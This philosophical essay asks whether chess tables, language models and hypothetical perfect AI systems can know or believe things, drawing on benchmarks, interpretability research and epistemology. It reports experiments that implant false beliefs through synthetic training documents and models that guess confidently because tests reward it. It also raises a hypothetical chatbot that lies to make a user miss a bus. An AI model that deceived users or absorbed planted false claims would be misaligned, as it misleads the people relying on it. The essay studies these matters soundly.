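It would be natural to say that the table doesn't know which positions are won, but the ignorance condition does not explain why. The rules determine the result of a position, so it could not have been different, but the table could have contained the wrong result, for example because of a damaged disk. So if storing the right result counted as knowing, the table could have failed to know it, and would meet the condition. An indestructible copy, made in a way that could not have gone wrong, would not meet the condition. But it would be odd to say that the ordinary table knows which positions are won and the perfect copy does not, since being liable to ignorance does not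 make the ordinary table a better candidate for knowledge.

The table seems to have no use for what it stores. The timetable at the bus stop contains the time of the last bus, but only Anna uses that information, by running to catch the bus. Similarly, the table does not play chess, want to win or draw any conclusion from its entries. Wolpert suggests a further requirement, that a knower must be able to answer questions about what it knows. This rules out a rock on the moon, which could otherwise count in the possible-situations model as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because sunlight changes its temperature. The table, together with a program that looks up positions, partly meets this requirement, since it can answer any question about who wins, but not why.

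The same difference appears when stored results are wrong. A pawn can become a knight instead of a queen, and occasionally only the knight wins. To calculate all positions with a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn, programmers have to generate 175 eight-piece endings, including that one. If they considered only promotion to a queen, they would need 8, but Lichess explains that some of the stored results would then be false. A disk fault can also change a correct result. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the files may contain checksums, numbers calculated from their contents, which can reveal such a change but not a result that was false from the start.

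In both cases the stored data contain an error. By Dretske's standard, the entry misrepresents the position, because its function is to show the result. That does not mean the table has made a mistake, just as a misprinted timetable is not mistaken about the buses. The table itself would be mistaken only if it treated a won position as drawn, and it does not treat positions as anything.

A chess program can choose its moves by consulting a table of stored results for different positions. If the table lists a won position as a draw, the program may avoid that position and miss its chance to win. This is an error by the program, caused by an error in the data. Suppose engineers then corrected the data and made it impossible to corrupt. The program would still choose its moves from the stored results, as before. If it had known that a certain position was won, it is hard to see why it would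 stop knowing this merely because it could no longer be wrong.

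## What do current AI systems get wrong, and can they tell?

The chess table stores results without using them for anything. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are better candidates for knowledge because they answer questions on almost any subject, write proofs and carry out plans. Developers train them first to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, and then to give useful answers.

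Like Anna, a language model can lack a fact, state a falsehood, or give some sign that it is uncertain. The ignorance and error conditions require only that a subject be able to fail, so a model's gaps and mistakes nearly meet them. But a false statement shows a false belief only if the model believes what it says, and a model can be ignorant only if it can know things. Davidson's requirement that believers recognise that they may be wrong is more demanding. Evidence that models meet it has to come from whether they can tell when they lack an answer or have given a wrong one.

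### Easy questions and a wrong sign

The strongest models of late 2026 still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy tasks. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

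Researchers at Google kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for non-experts to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They built a family of four closely related questions around each one they used. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions. Small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴).

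Some model had already failed each of these questions, so the figures do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the repeated tries are useful evidence about the ignorance condition, which applies to each truth separately. If a model answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, it could clearly have failed on the first. The five best models were able to answer all the questions, since they scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in several tries was enough.

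Questions about images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Current models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Models make mistakes in advanced work too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October, describing progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawals are about 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts, but the rate of errors may be higher because this counts only withdrawals within a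 day.

The sign error fits Davidson's point that mistakes depend on a background of truths. A sign is wrong only because the rest of the argument determines what it should have been. The company announced the withdrawal, so it is not evidence that the model could tell anything was wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In May 2025, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

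They trace such errors partly to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. To estimate how much is missing from the training text, they use an idea of Alan Turing's, which is to look at the share of a sample that occurs exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text occur only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. More exactly, in their simplified setting, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

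error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities may fail to match the training text, and usual training tends to make it small. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With *s* = 0.2, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent.

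The theorem does not make error inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that combines a calculator with a list of questions and answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. Like the cautious subject, this system would never say anything false if its list were correct, but it would lack nearly all the answers.

Some hallucinations in this literature are not errors in the philosophical sense. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, a "fact" is anything the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues allow errors to be falsehoods, which makes their version more relevant to the error condition.

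The later stages of training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Let *c* be the model's confidence, the probability that its answer is right. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, guessing scores *c* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model therefore gets a higher average score by guessing, even when it picks a birthday at random and has one chance in 365 of being right.

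Their remedy is to choose a threshold *t*, state it in the question, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

| Confidence | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
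|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the penalty, a model should decline at a confidence of 0.7 and answer at 0.8.

This explains why a model might answer confidently when it is unsure, but it assumes the model has something like a degree of confidence. A student who bluffs in an exam usually knows he is bluffing. If models are like that student, penalties can teach them to stop. If nothing inside a model distinguishes answers that are likely to be right from the others, penalties can only make it answer less often, and it will decline questions it would have got right as readily as those it would have got wrong.

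### Declining to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents its test as a measure of whether models can recall facts and decline to answer when they don't know enough. The test covers business, law, health, software and other fields, and it penalises wrong answers. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Kalai's formula gives a threshold of 0.5, so a model gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

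Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, publishes current results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12 per cent wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time (12 out of 21).

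This does not necessarily show that the model is poorly aware of its own ignorance. It attempts about 91 per cent of the questions and gets about 87 per cent of those right. Any system that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.5 will make many mistakes, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate. Under this scoring, a model that declined every doubtful question would lose points.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, which means that when they don't give the right answer, they nearly always decline or answer only in part. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8 per cent. The rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a system that declined every question would score 0. Only a system that gets many questions right and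 few wrong must be distinguishing those it can answer from those it can't.

Models have improved at both recall and restraint. Earlier in 2026, the best accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported was 57 per cent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' net scores. The improvement in recall is therefore probably larger than these figures suggest. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the models are not just repeating leaked answers.

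A model can say how confident it is, which is better than declining to answer. It is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 75 per cent of the answers it gives with 75 per cent confidence are correct. The leaderboard does not measure calibration, so a model that declines when it is sensible to do so might still claim to be 95 per cent sure of answers that are right only half the time.

Kalai and colleagues reprint an early example, OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched how often they were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. GPT-4 is now very old, and researchers read these probabilities from the model, which did not express them in words. The example still shows that a model can lose calibration during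 training that makes it more useful.

Good calibration alone would not satisfy Davidson. It may rain on three quarters of the days for which a forecasting program gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, but nobody concludes that the program has thoughts about whether its forecasts might be mistaken.

### Signals inside a model

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance in a model's internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many simpler patterns. Some of the patterns depended on whether the model recognised the subject of a question, such as an athlete or a film.

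Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these patterns affect what a model does or only accompany ignorance, and found that they influence whether a chat model refuses to answer. They had identified the patterns in the version of the model from before its chat training, which suggests that this training made use of a signal that was already there. The patterns also disrupt the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a subject to the point where the model produces its answer.

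These results suggest that models have some basis for declining to answer. But recognising a subject doesn't guarantee knowing the answer to a question about it. Anna may recognise an actor without knowing when he was born. A model that relied only on recognition would be most at risk of confident error when asked for obscure facts about familiar subjects.

Such a signal resembles the improved fuel gauge on Anna's bus, which goes blank when the float sticks but has no concept of a false reading. The model's signal is more sophisticated because it responds to a very wide range of subjects, but it too could make the model decline to answer without the model having any thought about its own ignorance. Davidson would require the model to grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is true.

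### What the user believes

One can test part of that by asking models about other people's beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true. The models confirmed true beliefs 92.1 per cent of the time, but false ones only 54.4 per cent. When the false belief belonged to a third person instead of the user, they were right 80.7 per cent of the time, so they did not treat every false belief as impossible.

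The version of the study published in 2025 tested 24 models with 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the most recent models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true information from false, but had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that".

The mistake resembles that of the three-year-olds in the experiment with Maxi's chocolate. Like the children, the models may be answering a question about the world instead of the one about someone's belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this with 500 true and 500 false claims on ten models that anyone can download, including some released in 2026. They also tried 17 other expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", the models were still 28 percentage points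 better at confirming true beliefs than false ones.

In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 per cent of the responses checked whether the claim was true. When it was false, those responses gave the right answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. To find out whether the checking caused the mistakes, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. These are the percentages of correct answers for false claims, averaged over the ten models:

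| What the user says | No instruction | Must check the claim | Must not check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One sentence therefore removes much of the problem, which suggests that the models could have answered correctly but misunderstood what the user was asking. Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

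The low figures for "I vaguely remember" may have another cause. Nguyen and Salim count "yes" as the right answer throughout, but people cannot strictly remember that something happened if it never did. If Anna says she vaguely remembers the bus leaving at midnight, but no bus ever has, she only seems to remember it. Some of the models' supposed mistakes may therefore be defensible. The same would be true of "know", which is not among the 18 expressions. The right answer to "I know that *p*. Do I know that *p*?" is "no" when *p* is false. This cannot explain the whole result, because people can believe, or be certain of, something false.

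More generally, the expected answer in the test is always "yes", so a program that said "yes" to everything would get full marks. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options to check that the models were not just choosing the first one, but this does not rule out a preference for the word "yes". So the instruction not to check the claim may have worked partly by encouraging the models to repeat what the user had said.

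Another of their experiments does control for this. As a model writes its answer, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier word. Nguyen and Salim weakened attention to the claim. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, then confirmed 71 per cent of false beliefs, up from 59 per cent. If it had just become more likely to say "yes", it should have done much worse when asked whether the same false claims were true, but its accuracy on that question fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

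Model size also seems to matter. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 downloadable models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Picking up on such implications is harder to do by copying than confirming a belief the user has just stated. To make their own test harder to pass by copying, Nguyen and Salim suggest asking "I believe that *p*. Do I not believe that *p*?"

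## When can an AI system be said to know or believe something?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a short argument that language models have beliefs. Models can say what the capital of France is, so people naturally take them to know it, and knowing is a special kind of believing. Anyone who doubts that models have beliefs will deny that they know the answer and say that they only contain it, as a timetable contains the time of the last bus. To get further, we need an account of belief that doesn't assume the believer is human.

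### Explaining what a system does

Interpretationism is probably the easiest account for an AI system to satisfy. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) roughly define it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was its best-known defender. Lederman and Mahowald argue that when models use new names to refer to new things, the models' beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than the details of how the models work. So anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs.

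Researchers can measure how well beliefs explain what models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models read games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the hidden werewolf. In the second, they decided whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, and in the third, they predicted the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions. For some, the models judged how likely something was, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. For others, they made a decision, such as whether to vote that player out or bet that the player was the werewolf.

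If a model has a belief about the player, a single number should account for all its answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z*. It runs from 0 to 1, and they assume that it affects decisions like this:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β × ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

Here *P* is the probability that the model takes the action, and α and β depend on the question. β is always positive, so the model is more likely to take the action when *z* is higher. A bet that gains 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if *z* is above 1/3. If the gain is 4 points instead, the bet is worth taking if *z* is above 1/5. A model with a *z* of 0.25 should therefore refuse the first bet and accept the second.

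Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the probabilities a model stated and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and often treated equivalent decisions differently when the wording changed.

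*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that a language model's degrees of confidence attach to phrasings rather than propositions. It says that a model whose confidence stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation, and across everything its beliefs entail, would be a counterexample. Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly answers this criticism. The strongest models came close to such coherence when the same decision appeared in different forms, but the experiment didn't cover translation.

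Interpretationism contains neither the ignorance condition nor the error condition. Suppose a model could not fail to know who the werewolf was. Its *z* would be 1 for the werewolf and 0 for everyone else, and it would take every bet on the truth, as a rational and certain believer would. Someone who also knew who the werewolf was could predict the model's votes from the facts alone. But someone who didn't know could find out from the model's votes by assuming that the model knew.

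### Looking inside

As Smolin and Wilder admit, a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside a model, because its behaviour is limited but researchers can inspect all of its internal activity. They look for some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read such marks from the activity. For a representation to count as belief-like, it should meet four standards, each to a reasonable degree:

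- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should do well.
- *Coherence*: they respect logic and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: they work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: they guide what the model writes.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that a model believes anything. One early probe correctly classified more than 80 per cent of simple statements of fact, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negative sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had probably detected something that accompanies truth only in simple sentences. Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal marks of truth by altering them. If they switch the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends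 a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the mark was guiding its advice.

This account includes a weak condition that error be possible. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list it as a separate standard because, they say, any representation of truth could give a claim the wrong value. A system that never made mistakes on its own could still meet the condition, because researchers could change by hand which claims it marks as true. The accuracy standard favours such a system, since it treats correct marks as better evidence of belief than incorrect ones.

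In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a broader programme, in which researchers would read a system's beliefs, goals and suppositions from its mechanisms and record them in a running "thought log". A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Nobody can yet produce such a log, but there has been some progress. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its activity. When they altered the activity to represent a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

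Chalmers holds that a good theory of what mental states are about must allow for misrepresentation, but he doesn't require every system to be capable of it. This requirement is even weaker than Herrmann and Levinstein's. He does treat errors as evidence about what a model believes. Repeatedly giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, but if the answer depends on how the question is asked, the model may have no stable belief.

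He also avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by extending his terms to simpler things, so that even a thermostat has a representation of the temperature. More recently, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2026) describes the models we talk to as at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) calls these terms useful but points out that Chalmers chose their definitions, so they don't settle whether models have beliefs.

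According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), language models strictly cannot make mistakes, because they output exactly what their data and design dictate. If so, the error condition would imply that they have no beliefs. But a stuck fuel gauge also does exactly what its parts make it do, and its reading can still be false, because its function is to show how much fuel is left. Developers train chatbots to answer questions, so a chatbot's answers can be wrong by a similar standard.

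### Finding out from the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues that the right kind of internal state isn't enough for a system to have beliefs about the world. The system must also be able to update its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he means this as a point about how to use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and then acts differently. If you ask a person whether a pot is full, they can go and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't.

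Shanahan doesn't mind people saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" something. In his view, the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain sight, then tools such as web search, and then robot bodies. Many systems now have sight and tools, so by his standard the word needs fewer caveats than it did in 2022.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss the difficulty that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change while people use it. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can still update its beliefs temporarily. If Anna tells a chatbot that the winter timetable started today, it can revise what it said about the last bus, although without a separate memory it will lose this information when the conversation ends.

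Shanahan's requirement is the closest of these to the ignorance condition, since nobody can find out what they have always known. But a system that registered every change to the timetable as it happened would keep revising its beliefs without ever being ignorant or wrong. The requirement also applies to the system as a whole, so a system that can revise its beliefs about buses may have others, for example about arithmetic, that it could never lose. A being that has always known the entire future most clearly fails the requirement, because it has nothing to find out.

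A system can also be too willing to revise. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for and found conversations that made models abandon basic commitments, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, although some newer models held out for longer. The user offered no evidence about the matter itself, only general scepticism or appeals to friendship. Giving in to such pressure isn't what Shanahan means by updating on evidence. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models don't hold these commitments as core beliefs, which leaves open whether they hold them as ordinary beliefs.

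### Implanting false beliefs

Another way to investigate belief is to give a model a false one and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and then tried three ways of making the model accept it:

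- *Prompting*: they put a persuasive message at the start of the conversation, choosing the most effective of 20 that another model had written.
- *Direct editing*: they altered the parts of the model associated with the relevant facts.
- *Document training*: they had a model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that supported the claim, and trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

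A model might repeat a false claim without believing it, so the researchers first tested whether it used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. After prompting or document training, models often gave answers that fitted the false claim, but direct editing worked poorly.

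They then tested whether the models would keep the claim when it was challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was obviously absurd, and they often argued for it against the other model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One model's response mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

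Finally, they used probes to find out whether a model represented the false claims as it represents truths. An ordinary probe mostly classified the claims as true after either prompting or document training. Prompted models often abandon such claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a stricter one. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing, and searched for any simple signal that separated false from true. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. After document training, the results were:

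| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | no |
| A plausible earlier event | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | in two cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | yes |
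| An obvious error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

The probe may have detected a claim because of the unusual style of the invented documents, rather than because the model disbelieved it. But the models' acceptance of the obvious errors was fragile in other ways too. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

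These results are good evidence that a model can be wrong in a fuller sense than a chess table with a wrong entry, because the claim about cakes affected the model's code, estimates and arguments, as a false belief would. Davidson would still ask whether the model could be surprised to learn the truth, and none of the tests measured that.

However, the experiment doesn't support the error condition, because all its tests could also apply to true claims. Suppose a training method could implant only truths. If these spread just as widely and survived the same challenges, there would be just as much reason to call them beliefs. Whether they were also knowledge would depend on how the trainers chose them. If the trainers had chosen them by tossing a coin, the model would be right only by luck.

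### From 90 to 100 per cent

Suppose that a system correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions in some field and meets every other requirement for knowledge. More training raises the number of correct answers to 990. Engineers then improve the system so that, given its make-up and the laws of nature, it cannot fail to know any of the answers. On the strict reading of the ignorance condition, it knows up to 900 answers at the first stage, up to 990 at the second, and none at the third, because it can no longer be ignorant of any of them.

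The system would start losing knowledge earlier, because the condition applies to each truth separately. Its knowledge would shrink as engineers made more of its answers secure.

A defender can reply, correctly, that getting everything right differs from being unable to fail. Testing would not reveal the difference. A system that errs independently on 0.3 per cent of questions still has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 1,000 in a row correctly (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Real machines can also lose power or have faulty chips, so probably none will ever be unable to fail. But this reply protects the condition only by making every real machine meet it. It also implies that a machine with a perfect record has knowledge only because something like a faulty chip could make it fail, which is hard to believe.

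A system that cannot be wrong may no longer be reporting facts. Suppose a bus company lets the system decide the timetable, so that the last bus leaves whenever the system says. The system's statements about the departure time can't be wrong, but only because there is no independent fact for them to match. One might reasonably say that the system decides when the bus leaves rather than knowing it.

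This answer identifies a real difference, but it doesn't justify the strict reading. In the timetable case, the system might not count as knowing because it creates the fact, but a system that cannot be wrong about chess or medicine doesn't create the facts it reports. Even in the timetable case the conclusion is doubtful, because if a manager at the bus company sets the departure times, people will say that the manager knows when the last bus leaves, and Anna would be sensible to ask the manager.

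*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason to deny that a perfect system knows anything. It argues that language models have no internal place where they can test, withdraw or defend a claim, that they distinguish only more likely from less likely continuations, and that this remains a problem when their answers are accurate. This overstates the case, because Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe separated true statements from false ones on subjects outside its training, which is some evidence that models represent the difference. But even if the criticism is right, it applies equally at 90 and 100 per cent accuracy, so it gives no reason to think that the system loses knowledge by improving.

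### Informants and thermometers

The philosopher Edward Craig argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people need the concept of knowledge because it helps them pick out good informants. When Anna asks "Who knows when the last bus leaves?", she is looking for someone she can rely on to tell her the truth. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time is a better informant than one right 90 per cent of the time, and a system that cannot be wrong is better still. On Craig's account, very reliable systems are therefore central cases of knowers. Anna needs the word "know" because some of the people she might ask are ignorant, but the one she chooses need not have been capable of ignorance.

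Craig also distinguished an informant from a source of information. If Anna sees Ben running to the bus stop, she can tell that the bus is about to leave, although he hasn't told her anything. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses the example of a thermometer, which indicates the temperature, though nobody asks whether it is sincere. People also ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know.

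*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, which would make them sources. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning, though people can still acquire knowledge from them. *The Inconsistency Critique*, by contrast, argues that people who treat a model as an informant implicitly grant that it can assert things and that it can properly be challenged or trusted. Many users do ask chatbots for their reasons and correct their errors. This is some evidence of how people think of chatbots, but people can be mistaken about what they are talking to.

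*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing mental states to it. If a model outputs the claim that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday but has no access to the tracking data, the claim is unjustified whatever is going on inside the model. This is a sensible way to judge answers, but it leaves open whether the model knows anything.

Even if an AI system could not be ignorant, people would still have to ask whether it was telling them what it knew, which is one of the main questions they ask about informants. A defender of the ignorance condition might suggest that such a system is a source rather than an informant. If Anna were sure that a system could not be wrong about buses, she would have no more reason to argue with it than with an accurate clock. But the system could know exactly when the last bus leaves and tell her something else.

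### What kind of body?

On the physicalist reading, all knowers are finite physical things. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's computations always run on physical hardware, and a data centre is finite because its chips and electricity are limited. Requiring knowers to be finite therefore does not rule out any machine.

A physicalist who wants to exclude machines has to say what kind of body a knower needs. The identity theory would exclude every data centre, but functionalism might not. Rundle, Kenny and Philipse look for behaviour, which a robot could display more easily than a chatbot. Being liable to ignorance would not help a machine meet any of these requirements, because losing data does not make a computer more like a brain, and a brain that could not forget would still be a brain.

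It is also harder to say who the knower is with machines. One data centre can run thousands of conversations with the same model. If Anna tells a chatbot that her party is now on Friday, the same model may not have that information when Ben asks about the party in another conversation. Chalmers suggests that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the model or the hardware.

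Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that the conversation matters. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. But a model's answer after one piece of reasoning usually still helped predict what it would do after another, so the model matters too.

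The ignorance condition can give different results for a model and for an entity that exists only within a single conversation. Suppose engineers put today's date at the start of every conversation. The model could have failed to know the date, since the engineers might have left it out, but the entity perhaps could not have. Under the condition, the model could then know the date while the entity could not, which would be strange.

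### Three systems compared

The accounts give different results for the chess endgame table, a present language model, and an imagined system that knows far more than all of humanity and can observe the world and act in it:

| Question | Endgame table | Present language model | Imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do beliefs best explain what it does? | no, looking up an entry explains it | often, for the strongest models | yes |
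| Does it represent truth and use this? | no | to some extent | probably, depending on its design |
| Could researchers log its attitudes? | at most, very simple ones like a thermostat's | in part | perhaps not in practice |
| Can it revise its views on evidence? | no | yes, within a conversation | yes |
| Is it a good informant? | no, but it is a good source | on many subjects | yes, if it is honest |
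| Could it have had the wrong answer or none? | yes | yes | yes, for most truths |

The last question, which corresponds to the ignorance condition, does not reliably show which systems know things. The table and the language model both pass, although only the model is a plausible knower. The imagined system is the best candidate on most of the other questions, but it would fail this one for any truth it could not have been ignorant of.

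The imagined system also raises a problem for Craig's account. Others must be able to recognise a good informant as likely to be right. If the system reported something that no human could check, people could judge it only by its record on other matters, and a perfect record on buses is weak evidence that it is right about distant galaxies. In mathematics, it could provide a proof that a simple program can check. On other subjects, it might know a great deal and still be a poor informant for us, which suggests that being a good informant is not quite the same as knowing.

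### Lies and moral status

Suppose a chatbot tells Anna that the last bus leaves at 11:10, when it leaves at 10:40. If the chatbot believes what it says, it has made a mistake. If it believes that the bus leaves at 10:40 and is trying to mislead her, it has lied. If it has no beliefs, its answer is more like a misprint. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because an up-to-date timetable would correct a mistake, but a chatbot that lies may already have one.

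As Smolin and Wilder point out, deception means knowingly misleading someone, so anyone who tests a model for lying assumes that it has beliefs. Researchers can use their method to check this assumption. For example, suppose the chatbot tells Anna that the last bus leaves at 11:10. If another user asks it to set an alarm for the last bus and it chooses a time before 10:40, that choice is evidence that it believes something other than what it told Anna.

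The error condition implies that a system that cannot have a false belief about anything has no beliefs. Such a system could not say something it believes to be false. If lying requires that, the system could not lie, even if it deliberately told Anna the wrong time to make her miss the bus. This is absurd, since a system that was never wrong would be in the best position to deceive people. A defender of the condition could give a separate account of lying for such a system, as Hacker does for lies about pain, but the account would have to mention something very much like what the system believes.

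Knowing or believing things does not by itself give a system moral status, that is, make it matter for its own sake. In Chalmers's broad sense of "represent", even a thermostat represents the temperature, and nobody thinks we owe it anything. He says the standard view is that current AI systems are not conscious and have no moral status. He thinks future systems that were conscious and could reflect rationally might have rights similar to ours.

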